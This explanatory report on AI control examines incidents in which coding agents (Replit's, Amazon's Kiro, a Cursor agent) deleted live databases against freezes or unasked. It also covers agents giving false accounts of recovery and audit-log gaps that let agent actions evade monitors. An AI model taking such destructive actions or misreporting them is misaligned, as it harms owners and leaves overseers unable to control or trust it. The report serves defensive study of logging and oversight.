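SaaStr runs a community for founders of software companies. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. About nine days in, the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr says the deletion erased 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction to the agent eleven times in capital letters. At many companies the system also rejects changes during a freeze, but on Replit the freeze was only a request. The agent also needed no approval to access live data, because Replit used one database for both development and the live app. SaaStr admits that it had never thought of this.

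Lemkin found the loss himself, apparently when he returned to the project on 18 July. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that it had destroyed the data in seconds. It also said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, which was false. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature.

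SaaStr calls the false answer an attempt at concealment, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so the answer may have been a bad guess. An owner who believed the answer would have given up on data that still existed.

On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke that one too. The same day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post quoted by NDTV. He announced that Replit was separating development databases from live ones.

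Replit's current documentation describes that separation, with the agent's sessions connected to the development database. This makes the same accident much less likely. However, an ordinary rollback now leaves databases unchanged by default, and restoring the live database takes a separate procedure, so a customer who remembers how Lemkin recovered his data might try an ordinary rollback first.

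### Amazon's cost tool, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, February 2026).

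Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but in this case the engineers did not need that approval. Amazon says that Kiro asks its user for authorisation by default, and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has not explained publicly why Kiro's request for authorisation didn't prevent the deletion. The engineer may have agreed to the change or turned the requests off.

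Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and saying that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. In the rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration, and it did not deny that the agent deleted the environment.

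Amazon does not say how it discovered the problem, although the lack of customer inquiries suggests that its own staff or monitoring detected it. Neither account mentions lost data or a restore from backup. The 13 hours were apparently spent getting the service running again, and the deletion may have been much quicker.

The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident involving another Amazon tool. Amazon told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the other incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements can be true if something went wrong but AWS's services kept working.

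Since December, AWS has required peer review for access to production systems. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon had set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, which would have made such problems more frequent.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-documented of the three accidents happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS and its infrastructure provider, Railway, both published detailed accounts, which agree on most of the facts.

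On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent had a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The volume held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

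PocketOS had created an access token for managing its web domains and left it in a file that the agent could read. It did not realise that the token gave access to everything in its Railway account. Crane says that Railway never warned him and that all Railway tokens are equally broad. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

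The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. Railway also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but this safeguard did not cover the older route for requests from software.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

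Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. Abdelwahab says, and Tom's Hardware also reports, that the customer now has all its data back. The backups restored the data but could not make up for the lost Saturday. PocketOS could not have planned on this recovery, because it didn't know the copies could be used this way.

### The log shows the employee

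When a request arrives with an engineer's login or token, the receiving system checks that the credential is valid and logs its owner. Abdelwahab writes that Railway carried out the agent's request exactly as it would have carried out one from an ordinary deployment script. The log entry is the same whether the engineer typed the command, her script sent it or her agent chose it.

This hardly mattered at PocketOS, where the founder knew what his agent had been doing, but it would matter in a company with 200 engineers who each run two agents. Suppose a database is deleted overnight and the log records the deletion under the name of an engineer who says she was asleep. To check whether an agent did it, investigators need the agent's session record, which may be on her laptop or with the tool's supplier, if anyone kept it. They then have to match that record to the log by time.

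In one way this is worse than the shared service account at the building-supplies firm, where investigators at least knew that four programs used the account. With an employee's account, investigators see a single name and may not realise that an agent could have taken the action.

Letting an agent use an engineer's permissions also weakens the other safeguards. If the log records the agent's actions under her name, a monitor meant to check only agents can't identify them, so it has to check everything the engineers do or rely on separate reports from the agents' software. An approval recorded under her name may not show that a person approved anything if her agent can also act in that system. The fastest way to stop the agent is to disable her account, which locks out the person who probably knows most about what it was doing.

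An agent's account of what happened, written after the event, is a poor substitute for a log. Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for one, and Crane treats the reply as a written confession. But Lemkin's agent was wrong about the backups, and Anthropic had to retract some of its claims about the July incidents because it had relied on what Claude said it believed. Railway confirms that Crane's agent deleted the volume without being asked, as the agent said, but the agent's stated reasons are much harder to check.

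Giving each agent a separate account would mean that the log shows the agent's name instead of the employee's. But it would not have saved PocketOS's database if the agent's account had the same token.

### The agent's fault or the company's?

Amazon says these are ordinary access mistakes. Many people took a similar view of PocketOS. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how the online debate turned against Crane. Lemkin mostly blamed the agent for ignoring and misleading him. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says this is not a story about one bad agent.

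Good evidence supports the access explanation, because broad permissions and the lack of an undo are also dangerous when a person is doing the work. *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, reports that a customer accidentally deleted a live project in June 2026 while clearing out empty duplicates. The customer doesn't mention an AI agent.

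But that customer had set out to delete something. The agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume in response to a credential problem in a test environment, which few engineers would do. Abdelwahab similarly writes that a person running a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

Calling such accidents user error overlooks why the engineer had wide permissions. A company grants them partly because it trusts her to know when not to use them. If her agent inherits those permissions, the company is relying on the model's judgement instead, even though nobody has changed a setting. The permissions may have been too broad for years without causing trouble.

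The two explanations lead to different remedies. A company that blames the agent will look for a better model, write firmer instructions and test how the agent behaves. If the tests go well, it might reasonably leave the permissions alone. A company that blames the agent's access will narrow the permissions and require a second approval for every tool, and may see no reason to track agents separately.

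For AI control, the access remedies are clearly the better starting point because they don't depend on the model's judgement. Waiting for a better model has also worked poorly so far. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that three months after the PocketOS accident, the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

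The access view is less convincing when it implies that agents need no special attention. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Testing whether they are would require comparing how often engineers make destructive mistakes with and without agents, for example per thousand sessions with production access. A company can't easily make this comparison if its logs record both kinds of session under the engineer's name.

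The largest public collection of such accidents can't be used to calculate the rate either. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 cases in which AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a security company that sells protection against this kind of damage and launched a product called Agent Guardian that summer.

Cyera's researchers started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press, research and online forums. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and sorted the records, and the researchers then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they call verified and relevant to businesses, including the 188.

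The count of 188 incidents is imprecise. Halamish and Tokarev first define them as cases of direct harm with no attacker, and later as cases that involved companies' production systems. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. They also list three separate incidents that each produced a bill of $47,000, which could be a coincidence or one incident counted three times. They report that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Railway had reported a full recovery about a month earlier.

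The collection is still evidence that PocketOS was not an isolated case. It includes 65 incidents of deletion or destroyed code, mostly involving coding agents. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the spread of these agents. More use or more press attention would produce that pattern even if each agent had become safer. Cyera thinks that companies report only a fraction of such incidents. That is plausible, but Cyera sells protection and has a commercial interest in saying so.

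### Too fast for review

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so it was over before any reviewer could have read the log. OpenAI's rule allows an hour even for its most serious alerts, which is 400 times as long.

Some accidents are slower. The table shows how much of the harm a company could have prevented by stopping the agent an hour after the trouble began, assuming the harm built up at a steady rate. The second case comes from TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, and the last two come from Halamish and Tokarev.

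| Accident | Time taken | Preventable by stopping after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's live database deleted | 9 seconds | None |
| 48,000 of a developer's files deleted | 103 seconds | None |
| $4,200 spent by a coding agent stuck in a loop | 3 hours | About two-thirds |
| 2.3 million calls to an outside service by an agent stuck in a loop | A weekend (taken as 48 hours) | About 98% |

Monitoring after the fact is therefore useful against runaway spending, as is a simple spending limit. For deletions, a company needs either approval beforehand or a delay before they become permanent.

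Approval is the stronger protection when the person giving it understands the request. But it slows the agent down, and frequent requests can lead people to approve them carelessly, as happens with weekly token approvals. A delay can help even if nobody recognises a bad request in advance. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a 48-hour period for undoing the deletion would have been more than enough. The period has to apply to every route to deletion, and the agent must not be able to shorten it with its credentials.

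Delays also suit payments, which a bank can hold, but they don't help once a password has leaked. They work only if somebody notices the harm in time. A missing database is hard to overlook, but Halamish and Tokarev also count 23 "silent" failures in which, for example, an agent invented records or reported that broken code had passed its tests. Such failures are probably underrepresented in any public collection, because a company has to discover one before it can report it. If nobody notices a changed bank account number for a month, the newer backups will contain the wrong number too. An agent with bad goals would presumably prefer harm that goes unnoticed to a deletion.

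Backups are the last resort, and they can fail even when the loss is obvious. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

Companies also need to check that an undo feature works. After the PocketOS accident, Railway announced that all deletions through its software interface would be reversible for 48 hours. Two months later, a Railway staff member told the customer with the deleted project, in the support thread, that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made on the website, and that deletions by command or by software were immediate and permanent. Either the April change did not cover every method of deletion or the staff member was mistaken. A customer could find out in a few minutes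 by creating an empty project, deleting it the way its agents would, and trying to restore it.

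## Incomplete logs and old systems in the US government

An audit log that shows an agent's actions under an employee's name is still much better than no log. Many large organisations run systems that record very little, but outsiders know about private companies mostly from the companies' own survey answers. The US government is better documented. In August 2021 the White House ordered federal agencies to log nearly everything that happened in their computer systems, and public auditors later checked their progress.

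Most of the agencies failed despite having a written standard, fixed deadlines and a presidential order. Their experience shows how hard it is for organisations with a lot of old software to raise *r*, the share of harmful actions that reach a monitor in a complete and accurate record.

### The order to log everything

The order, M-21-31, came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. It followed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which foreign hackers got into federal networks through a company whose network-monitoring software many agencies used.

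*Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) gave each kind of log a priority based on how useful it is for detecting threats. An agency reached a tier only when all its bureaus kept every log the tier required. The last column below shows where 23 civilian agencies stood two years later, according to *Cybersecurity* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

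| Tier | Main logs required | Deadline | Agencies at this tier, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Top-priority logs missing or incomplete | None | 17 |
| 1, basic | Accounts and passwords, operating systems, network traffic, cloud services | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Also databases, most applications, phones | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | Also mainframes and software updates | August 2023 | 3 |

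Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in storage that staff could search quickly, then for another 18 months in cheaper storage. Each entry needed an accurate time, a device identifier and, "where appropriate", the user's name and the command. If logging stopped unexpectedly, an alert had to go out almost immediately and somebody had to find out why. A similar rule at Anthropic might have shortened the eleven-month gap in its filters.

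Some of these requirements would have suited a company that uses AI agents well. Young's examples of top-priority records include which financial records each user opened, the sort of detail that the building-supplies firm's accounting system lacks. By the third tier, agencies had to watch for unusual behaviour by machine identities as well as by people.

The order gave the lowest priority to logs from mainframes, the large central computers that still run many of the government's oldest programs, along with changes to the list of words that a spam filter looks for. An agency whose payment program ran on a mainframe could probably have read the order as requiring that program's records either first or last.

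### Why most agencies missed the deadlines

The 17 agencies at tier 0 had not completed the first tier a year after its deadline. They included the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was helping the other agencies to comply.

The scoring makes the failure look worse than it was. An agency with a single non-compliant system stayed at tier 0, and one official told GAO that his agency was still rated tier 0 after meeting 98 per cent of the requirements for tier 1. These counts therefore can't be converted into a value for *r*, because tier 0 would have included agencies that logged almost everything as well as agencies that logged almost nothing.

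Officials at 17 agencies cited funding or other resources as an obstacle, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had gaps in their technology or complicated existing systems, such as legacy systems, and eight were short of staff. One agency collected about 7 terabytes of logs a day, kept them for a year, and estimated that it would have to collect 70 terabytes a day. Over the required 30 months, that comes to roughly 64,000 terabytes before any compression, compared with the roughly 2,600 it already stored. Another agency expected the work to take more than nine years unless it got enough money for contractors.

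Legacy systems were only part of the problem. The requirements did not cover mainframe logs until the third tier, and most agencies had already failed to meet the first. Old equipment could still have held them back at that first tier, because it covered every operating system, including those no longer supported by their makers.

The three successful agencies were the Department of Agriculture, the Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation. Officials at the first two credited work that had begun before the order. Agriculture had been merging its security centres, and the Small Business Administration had been streamlining its security services. An organisation with fewer separate systems can presumably log them all more easily.

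Later progress is hard to judge. GAO had recommended that 19 agencies finish the work, and still listed all 19 recommendations as open in May 2026, almost three years after the final deadline. "Open" means only that GAO had not received enough evidence to close them, so some of these agencies may have improved considerably.

### The email theft of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated serious incidents for the government, reported in 2024 that the hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

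The State Department noticed the theft on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The department was paying for a more expensive Microsoft licence that included a log of when somebody accessed the messages in a mailbox. Its security staff had written their own rule to raise an alert when that log showed unusual access. Customers with the standard licence did not get the log, so they could not have used the same rule.

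Government policy had already addressed this problem. Young lists Microsoft's audit logs with "Advanced Audit Features" among the top-priority logs, and every agency should have had them by August 2022, about nine months before the theft.

The State Department was still at tier 0 in August 2023, two months after it detected the hackers. It had the log that mattered in this case, so it must have lacked something else on the list. The tiers are therefore a poor guide to whether an agency would notice a particular kind of harm.

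This is fairly encouraging for a company that cannot log everything. The State Department caught the theft with one detailed log of the right activity, an alert based on that log, and staff who followed up the alert. But the staff had to guess in advance what a theft would look like, which is easier for mailboxes than for an agent that could do harm in any system it can reach. They also did not catch it especially quickly, since Microsoft dated the earliest access to the middle of May.

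According to CISA, Microsoft announced later in 2023 that public bodies would get expanded logs whatever licence they had. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that CISA and Microsoft tried the free logs with a handful of agencies in 2024 and eventually extended them to all agencies. The licence fee is no longer an obstacle, but agencies still have to store the logs and find people to read them.

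### When the supplier loses the record

A customer that relies on a supplier's logs depends on the supplier to keep collecting them. For about two and a half weeks in September 2024, Microsoft lost some customers' security logs, including records of sign-ins, because of a bug in its monitoring software. Microsoft said the cause was not an attack. The customers could not recover the missing entries, because they had never had a copy.

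A loss like this is hard for the customer to notice. If a log stops completely, an alert of the kind the 2021 order required will catch it, but if some entries still arrive, the gap may look like a quiet week. Regular test cases can expose missing entries as well as a silent monitor. If staff create a test sign-in every hour and the supplier is losing a random 10 per cent of entries, the chance that all 24 of a day's test entries arrive is 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent, so the test would probably reveal the problem within a day. It would be less reliable if the losses affected only some servers or some kinds of event, since the test sign-ins might not be among them.

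New software can also keep incomplete logs. In 2025 a security researcher found that some activity by Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was missing from customers' audit logs, and Microsoft fixed the fault.

Still, a modern platform can make logging much easier. Cloud.gov, a government service that hosts agencies' applications, gives its customers the basic tier of logging "out-of-the-box", according to its guide *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*. But an agency first has to move its application there, which may be the hardest part if the application is old.

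### The replacement order of May 2026

OMB withdrew the 2021 order on 22 May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) says the order improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. In the new order, he asks agencies to prioritise the logs that help them spot an intrusion as it happens or reconstruct it later.

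It also replaces the all-or-nothing scoring with percentages. Agencies now rate each system by what percentage of its equipment and software is in a central inventory, and what percentage of that inventory has usable logs. Multiplying the two minimum percentages gives the smallest share of the equipment that staff could investigate. The deadlines run from 20 August, when CISA published the technical guidance that the order required, according to *The LRA Is Here and the Clock Is Ticking*, a podcast from the technology supplier Swish Data.

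| Level | Deadline | Equipment in the inventory | Inventory with usable logs | Equipment with usable logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December 2026 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 6 July 2027 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | None | 95% | 95% | 90% |

These targets are more realistic than the old ones and reward an agency for logging most of its equipment, but they leave a large gap for AI control. An agency could reach level 3 with no usable logs from almost a fifth of the equipment in a system, probably including the oldest machines, which are the hardest to log. In a system of one mainframe and 19 ordinary servers, an agency could leave out the mainframe and still report 95 per cent. The order does tell CISA to emphasise the most valuable and sensitive systems in its guidance, which may discourage such omissions.

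The new order cuts the time that agencies must keep logs from 30 months to 12. This saves a lot of storage, but an agency that deleted its logs after a year would have lost those from the first three months of the SolarWinds campaign, which began in September 2019 and was discovered about 15 months later, in December 2020. Twelve months of logs would have covered Anthropic's January incident, which staff found after about seven months.

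It is less clear how long staff must be able to search the logs quickly. Vought sets a minimum of six months for every agency, but the table of levels lists only three months for level 3 and six months only for level 4, which has no deadline.

Agencies must collect logs that let them determine "the identity used" for an operation. A log that names only a shared service account satisfies that wording, even though it does not show who used the account. The order mentions AI as a tool for attackers and an aid to security staff, but it does not require agencies to record their own AI agents' actions separately from people's.

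CyberScoop quotes one observer who praised the new order and an analyst who questioned the harm of withdrawing the old one before all the new directives were ready. Agencies waited 90 days for CISA's guidance, but the order's basic requirements applied in the meantime. Agencies had moved so slowly since 2021 that the wait probably made little difference to what they logged.

CISA's guidance may be more useful than the percentages, because it covers log quality. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* explains that a system can be fully connected to the central store while its logs are still useless in an incident. Entries may arrive too late, carry unreliable times or lack important details, or software may have reduced them to summaries that give an investigator too little information. The guidance treats anything an AI tool concludes from the logs as derived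 data, and advises agencies to keep it linked to the original records so that people can check or challenge it. A company that uses a model as its monitor would be wise to do the same.

### Why old systems record so little

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies 11 of the federal government's most critical legacy systems, at agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. These languages make it harder to add logs.

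Suppose a benefits program from the 1980s logs each payment but not changes to the recipient's address or bank account. To log those changes, programmers would have to find every place in the code where they can happen, add logging there, and test that the payments are still correct. Few people know the language, and perhaps nobody who wrote the program still works at the agency. The agency also can't take the program offline for long, because people are waiting for the money. A manager could reasonably decide that a better log isn't worth the risk of a missed payment run.

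The mainframe itself may be less of a problem than people think. Its operating system can keep detailed records of which programs ran and which files they opened, and the 2021 order listed these among the logs to collect. But such a record shows only that the benefits program opened the file of recipients, which it does thousands of times a day. A trusted monitor would need to know that one recipient's bank account changed. The records may also be in a format that modern security software can't read. The 2021 order required agencies to convert awkward formats before adding them to the central store, so somebody had to write and maintain a converter for each one.

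Even a complete log from an old system may not show who acted. Most people use the system through a newer website or program, which sends everyone's requests through one shared account. Investigators then have to match the two systems' logs by time.

This works only if the two clocks agree. Suppose the old system handles 50 requests a second through the shared account, and its clock may be up to two seconds fast or slow. Each entry could then match any request in a four-second window, or about 200 requests. The content of the request will often narrow this down, but not if the old system logs only an account name and a type of transaction. Both of OMB's orders require the accurate times that this matching depends on.

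Logs from old systems may also arrive late. The 2021 order required agencies to forward their logs to a central store almost immediately. On a modern server, a small program does this continuously, but its maker may not support a 30-year-old operating system. An old system may instead write out its log once a night. Investigators can still use that log, but it reaches a monitor too late to stop a payment made that morning.

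Some equipment can't produce logs. Vought asks CISA for advice on such equipment, which includes some industrial controls and internet-connected devices. Swish Data says it may also sit on a separate network, belong to an outside contractor, or be too fragile to scan, and recommends passively monitoring the traffic around it. This doesn't disturb the equipment and can show which computers connected and when, but it usually can't show what the equipment did with a command.

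Replacing these systems would solve most of these problems, but it is slow. GAO (2025) reports that the government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 per cent of it on running and maintaining existing systems. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten critical systems that GAO identified in 2019 as most in need of it. GAO's newer review found that eight of the 11 systems it covered lacked a fully documented modernisation plan. An agency that wants to use AI agents in the next few years should assume that most of its old systems will still be there.

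### Whether old systems also keep agents out

Old systems might make up for their poor logs by limiting what an agent can reach, because a program with no modern interface is hard to connect to anything. If an agent cannot reach the benefits program, the program's inability to log the agent's actions doesn't matter for AI control. Limiting access this way also requires no monitor and nobody on call.

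The earlier formula gives a way to compare the two effects. Assume that the organisation knows about all its agents. Let *a* be the share of possible harmful actions that the old system leaves open to an agent. The share that an agent could carry out without anyone stopping it is then

*a* × (1 − *r* × *d* × *s*)

Suppose a modern system leaves every action open, so *a* is one, but records 90 per cent of them, while an old one records 30 per cent. The monitor flags 95 per cent of what it receives in both cases. (All these figures are invented.)

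| Flagged actions that staff stop in time | Not stopped, modern system | Not stopped, old system if it blocks nothing | Share the old system must block to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.5% | 71.5% | 80% |
| Half | 57% | 86% | 33% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The argument for old systems is therefore strongest in organisations that respond slowly. If nobody acts on alerts in time, better logs don't prevent any harm, but anything that obstructs the agent still helps. A company that responds quickly loses much more protection when its logs are poor, so it should accept poor logs only if the old system is very restrictive.

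Many old systems are less isolated than they look. GAO describes federal systems as often interconnected with other internal and external networks, including the internet. Old systems are connected because the public and other agencies need the information in them. Each connection was made for some newer program, and an agent that can use that program's account can do whatever the connection allows. This is how the building-supplies firm's agent could open the rival's old ledger.

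Agents also don't necessarily need a modern interface, because some can operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, as a clerk would. With a clerk's login, such an agent may be able to use an old terminal program that other software could not easily use.

How well an old system blocks harmful actions by an AI agent depends on how narrow the connection to it is. A payroll system that accepts one file a night, in a fixed format and with a limit on the total, could well block 80 per cent of the harmful things an agent might try. A system that gives any approved program full access to its database blocks almost nothing, however old it is. An organisation can find out which kind it has by listing the accounts that can reach the old system and what each may do there.

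The protection can also disappear when the organisation starts using agents. To make an agent useful, somebody will probably build a new connection to the old system, which removes the isolation without improving the log. However, the connection is modern software that the organisation controls, so its programmers can make it accept only a short list of requests and record each one, with the agent's name, before passing it on. That costs far less than rewriting the benefits program, and it would give the monitor a usable record of the agent's requests, as long as the agent has no other way into the system.

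## How common these conditions are, and what they do to a monitor

Public auditors have checked how well US agencies keep logs, but almost nobody does this for private companies. The main evidence about companies comes from surveys, and security vendors paid for most of those covering AI agents. The results vary widely, partly because the surveys' questions and respondents differ, but they give a rough idea of how often companies lose track of agents or let them share accounts. One survey also provides a figure for the formula for the share of harmful actions caught in time.

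### Shared and borrowed accounts

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, collected 228 online responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Baron (2026) reports which identity respondents said an agent typically uses when it acts.

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
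|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity of its own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174 per cent because respondents could choose more than one. In the 43 per cent of organisations that reported shared accounts, at least some agents use one, but others may have proper identities.

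In response to another question in the same survey, only 11 per cent said that a shared or generic account typically determines an agent's access, while 23 per cent chose the permissions of the person making the request. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives by a company that sells identity software, found that 21 per cent govern agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. So shared accounts may be the main arrangement at only a tenth to a fifth of organisations, although about two-fifths use them somewhere. The two-fifths figure matters more for attribution, because a single agent on a shared account is enough to cause the invoice firm's problem.

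Baron also reports that 68 per cent of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. That figure counts everyone who didn't choose "very clearly", so it presumably includes many who can usually tell them apart. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever initiated it. Both results can be true where agents use employees' logins, because the log then identifies the right person but not the agent.

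Agents are also harder to contain when they use borrowed accounts. In Baron's survey, 52 per cent of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, and 74 per cent agreed that agents often get more access than they need. The 74 per cent figure reflects opinion, not measured access, and most of those respondents agreed only "somewhat".

The number of companies that have agents with credentials is less clear. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 73 per cent use "agentic AI or automations" requiring credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* gives 74 per cent for the same survey, which covered more than 500 security professionals. A script that copies files every night is also an automation, so neither figure shows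 how many companies have agents. Another 5 per cent didn't know whether they had any. No more than 40 per cent of the organisations used any one safeguard, such as approvals or audit trails.

### Agents that nobody has listed

The surveys disagree most about whether organisations can inventory their machine identities and agents. Delinea, another seller of identity software, commissioned a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries whose organisations were already using or piloting AI. In its *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), 82 per cent were very confident that they could find the machine identities with access to their production systems. The security executives in Okta's survey were asked specifically about agents, and 47 per cent were confident that they could identify all of them, including fewer than 30 per cent who chose "strongly agree".

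The figure is lower again when organisations are asked whether they have a list of their AI agents. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), based on a survey commissioned by the identity company Strata, reports that 21 per cent of organisations kept a real-time register. Another 32 per cent had a register that was not updated in real time, so about half had some kind of list.

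| What the survey asked about | Share of organisations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident of finding machine identities in production | 82% | Delinea |
| Confident of identifying every agent | 47% | Okta |
| Any register of agents | 53% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| A real-time register of agents | 21% | Cloud Security Alliance |

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, asked what share of a company's agents anyone monitors, which is closer to what the formula needs. According to the method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, a research firm surveyed 750 technology leaders in December 2025. Two-thirds were in the US and the rest in the UK, all at firms with at least 250 employees.

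Gravitee's publicity seems to have reversed a finding from its own report. Gravitee (2026) announced that 47 per cent of agents were not actively monitored or secured. A blogger, t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, in *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, cites the full report as finding that 47.1 per cent were actively monitored or secured. The blogger's version is probably right, because Gravitee also estimates that more than 1.5 million of about 3 million agents are ungoverned. That estimate fits 53 per cent unmonitored (about 1.6 million) better than 47 per cent (about 1.4 million). The blog post's title overstates the finding, however, because an unmonitored agent can still have a security log that nobody reads.

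Agents that employees bring in themselves are the most likely to be missing from any list. Okta's survey found at least some unsanctioned AI in use at 68 per cent of organisations. In Delinea's survey, 53 per cent of respondents regularly come across it, but only 28 per cent of all respondents say they can detect it in real time.

IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, which IBM sponsored and analysed. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, which examines the results, reports that 43 per cent of security incidents involved shadow AI, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

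The increase doesn't seem to come from more routine checking, because the share of organisations that regularly audit for unsanctioned AI fell from 34 to 29 per cent. But investigators may now look harder for unsanctioned AI after a breach, and each year's study covers different companies.

The 43 per cent figure also doesn't measure how dangerous shadow AI is. Every organisation in the study had a breach, so there is no comparison with companies that used unapproved tools and weren't breached. The figure is much more worrying if "involves" means that the tool played a part in the breach than if it means only that somebody was using it. In the second case, 43 per cent is lower than Okta's 68 per cent for organisations in general.

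There is less survey evidence about old systems. When Delinea asked where gaps in finding identities were most likely to persist, 51 per cent of respondents named AI-related environments and 27 per cent named legacy or on-premises systems. Only 14 per cent said the biggest barrier to reducing agents' permanent access was architecture or legacy dependencies, while 25 per cent named worries about performance or reliability.

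This suggests that companies find it harder to keep track of new agents than of old systems. But old systems aren't necessarily easier to monitor, since a mainframe can be on every list and still log very little, as happens at some US agencies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that on-premises systems had more breaches in IBM's study than any type of cloud, but that may only reflect how much companies keep on them.

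The surveys show fragmentation more clearly. In Baron's survey, 28 per cent of organisations said the security team was mainly responsible for agents' access, 21 per cent said developers, 19 per cent said IT, and 9 per cent said nobody clearly was. In the Strata survey, 60 per cent of the registers are in a custom or standalone database and 42 per cent are in the company's identity system, with some in both. A company with a fairly complete set of lists could still be unable to say how many agents it has.

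### Confidence and practice

Delinea emphasises the contrast between the 82 per cent of respondents who are very confident that they can find machine identities and the 30 per cent who check in real time how those identities and their AI agents are used. It follows that between 52 and 70 per cent of respondents are very confident but have no real-time checks.

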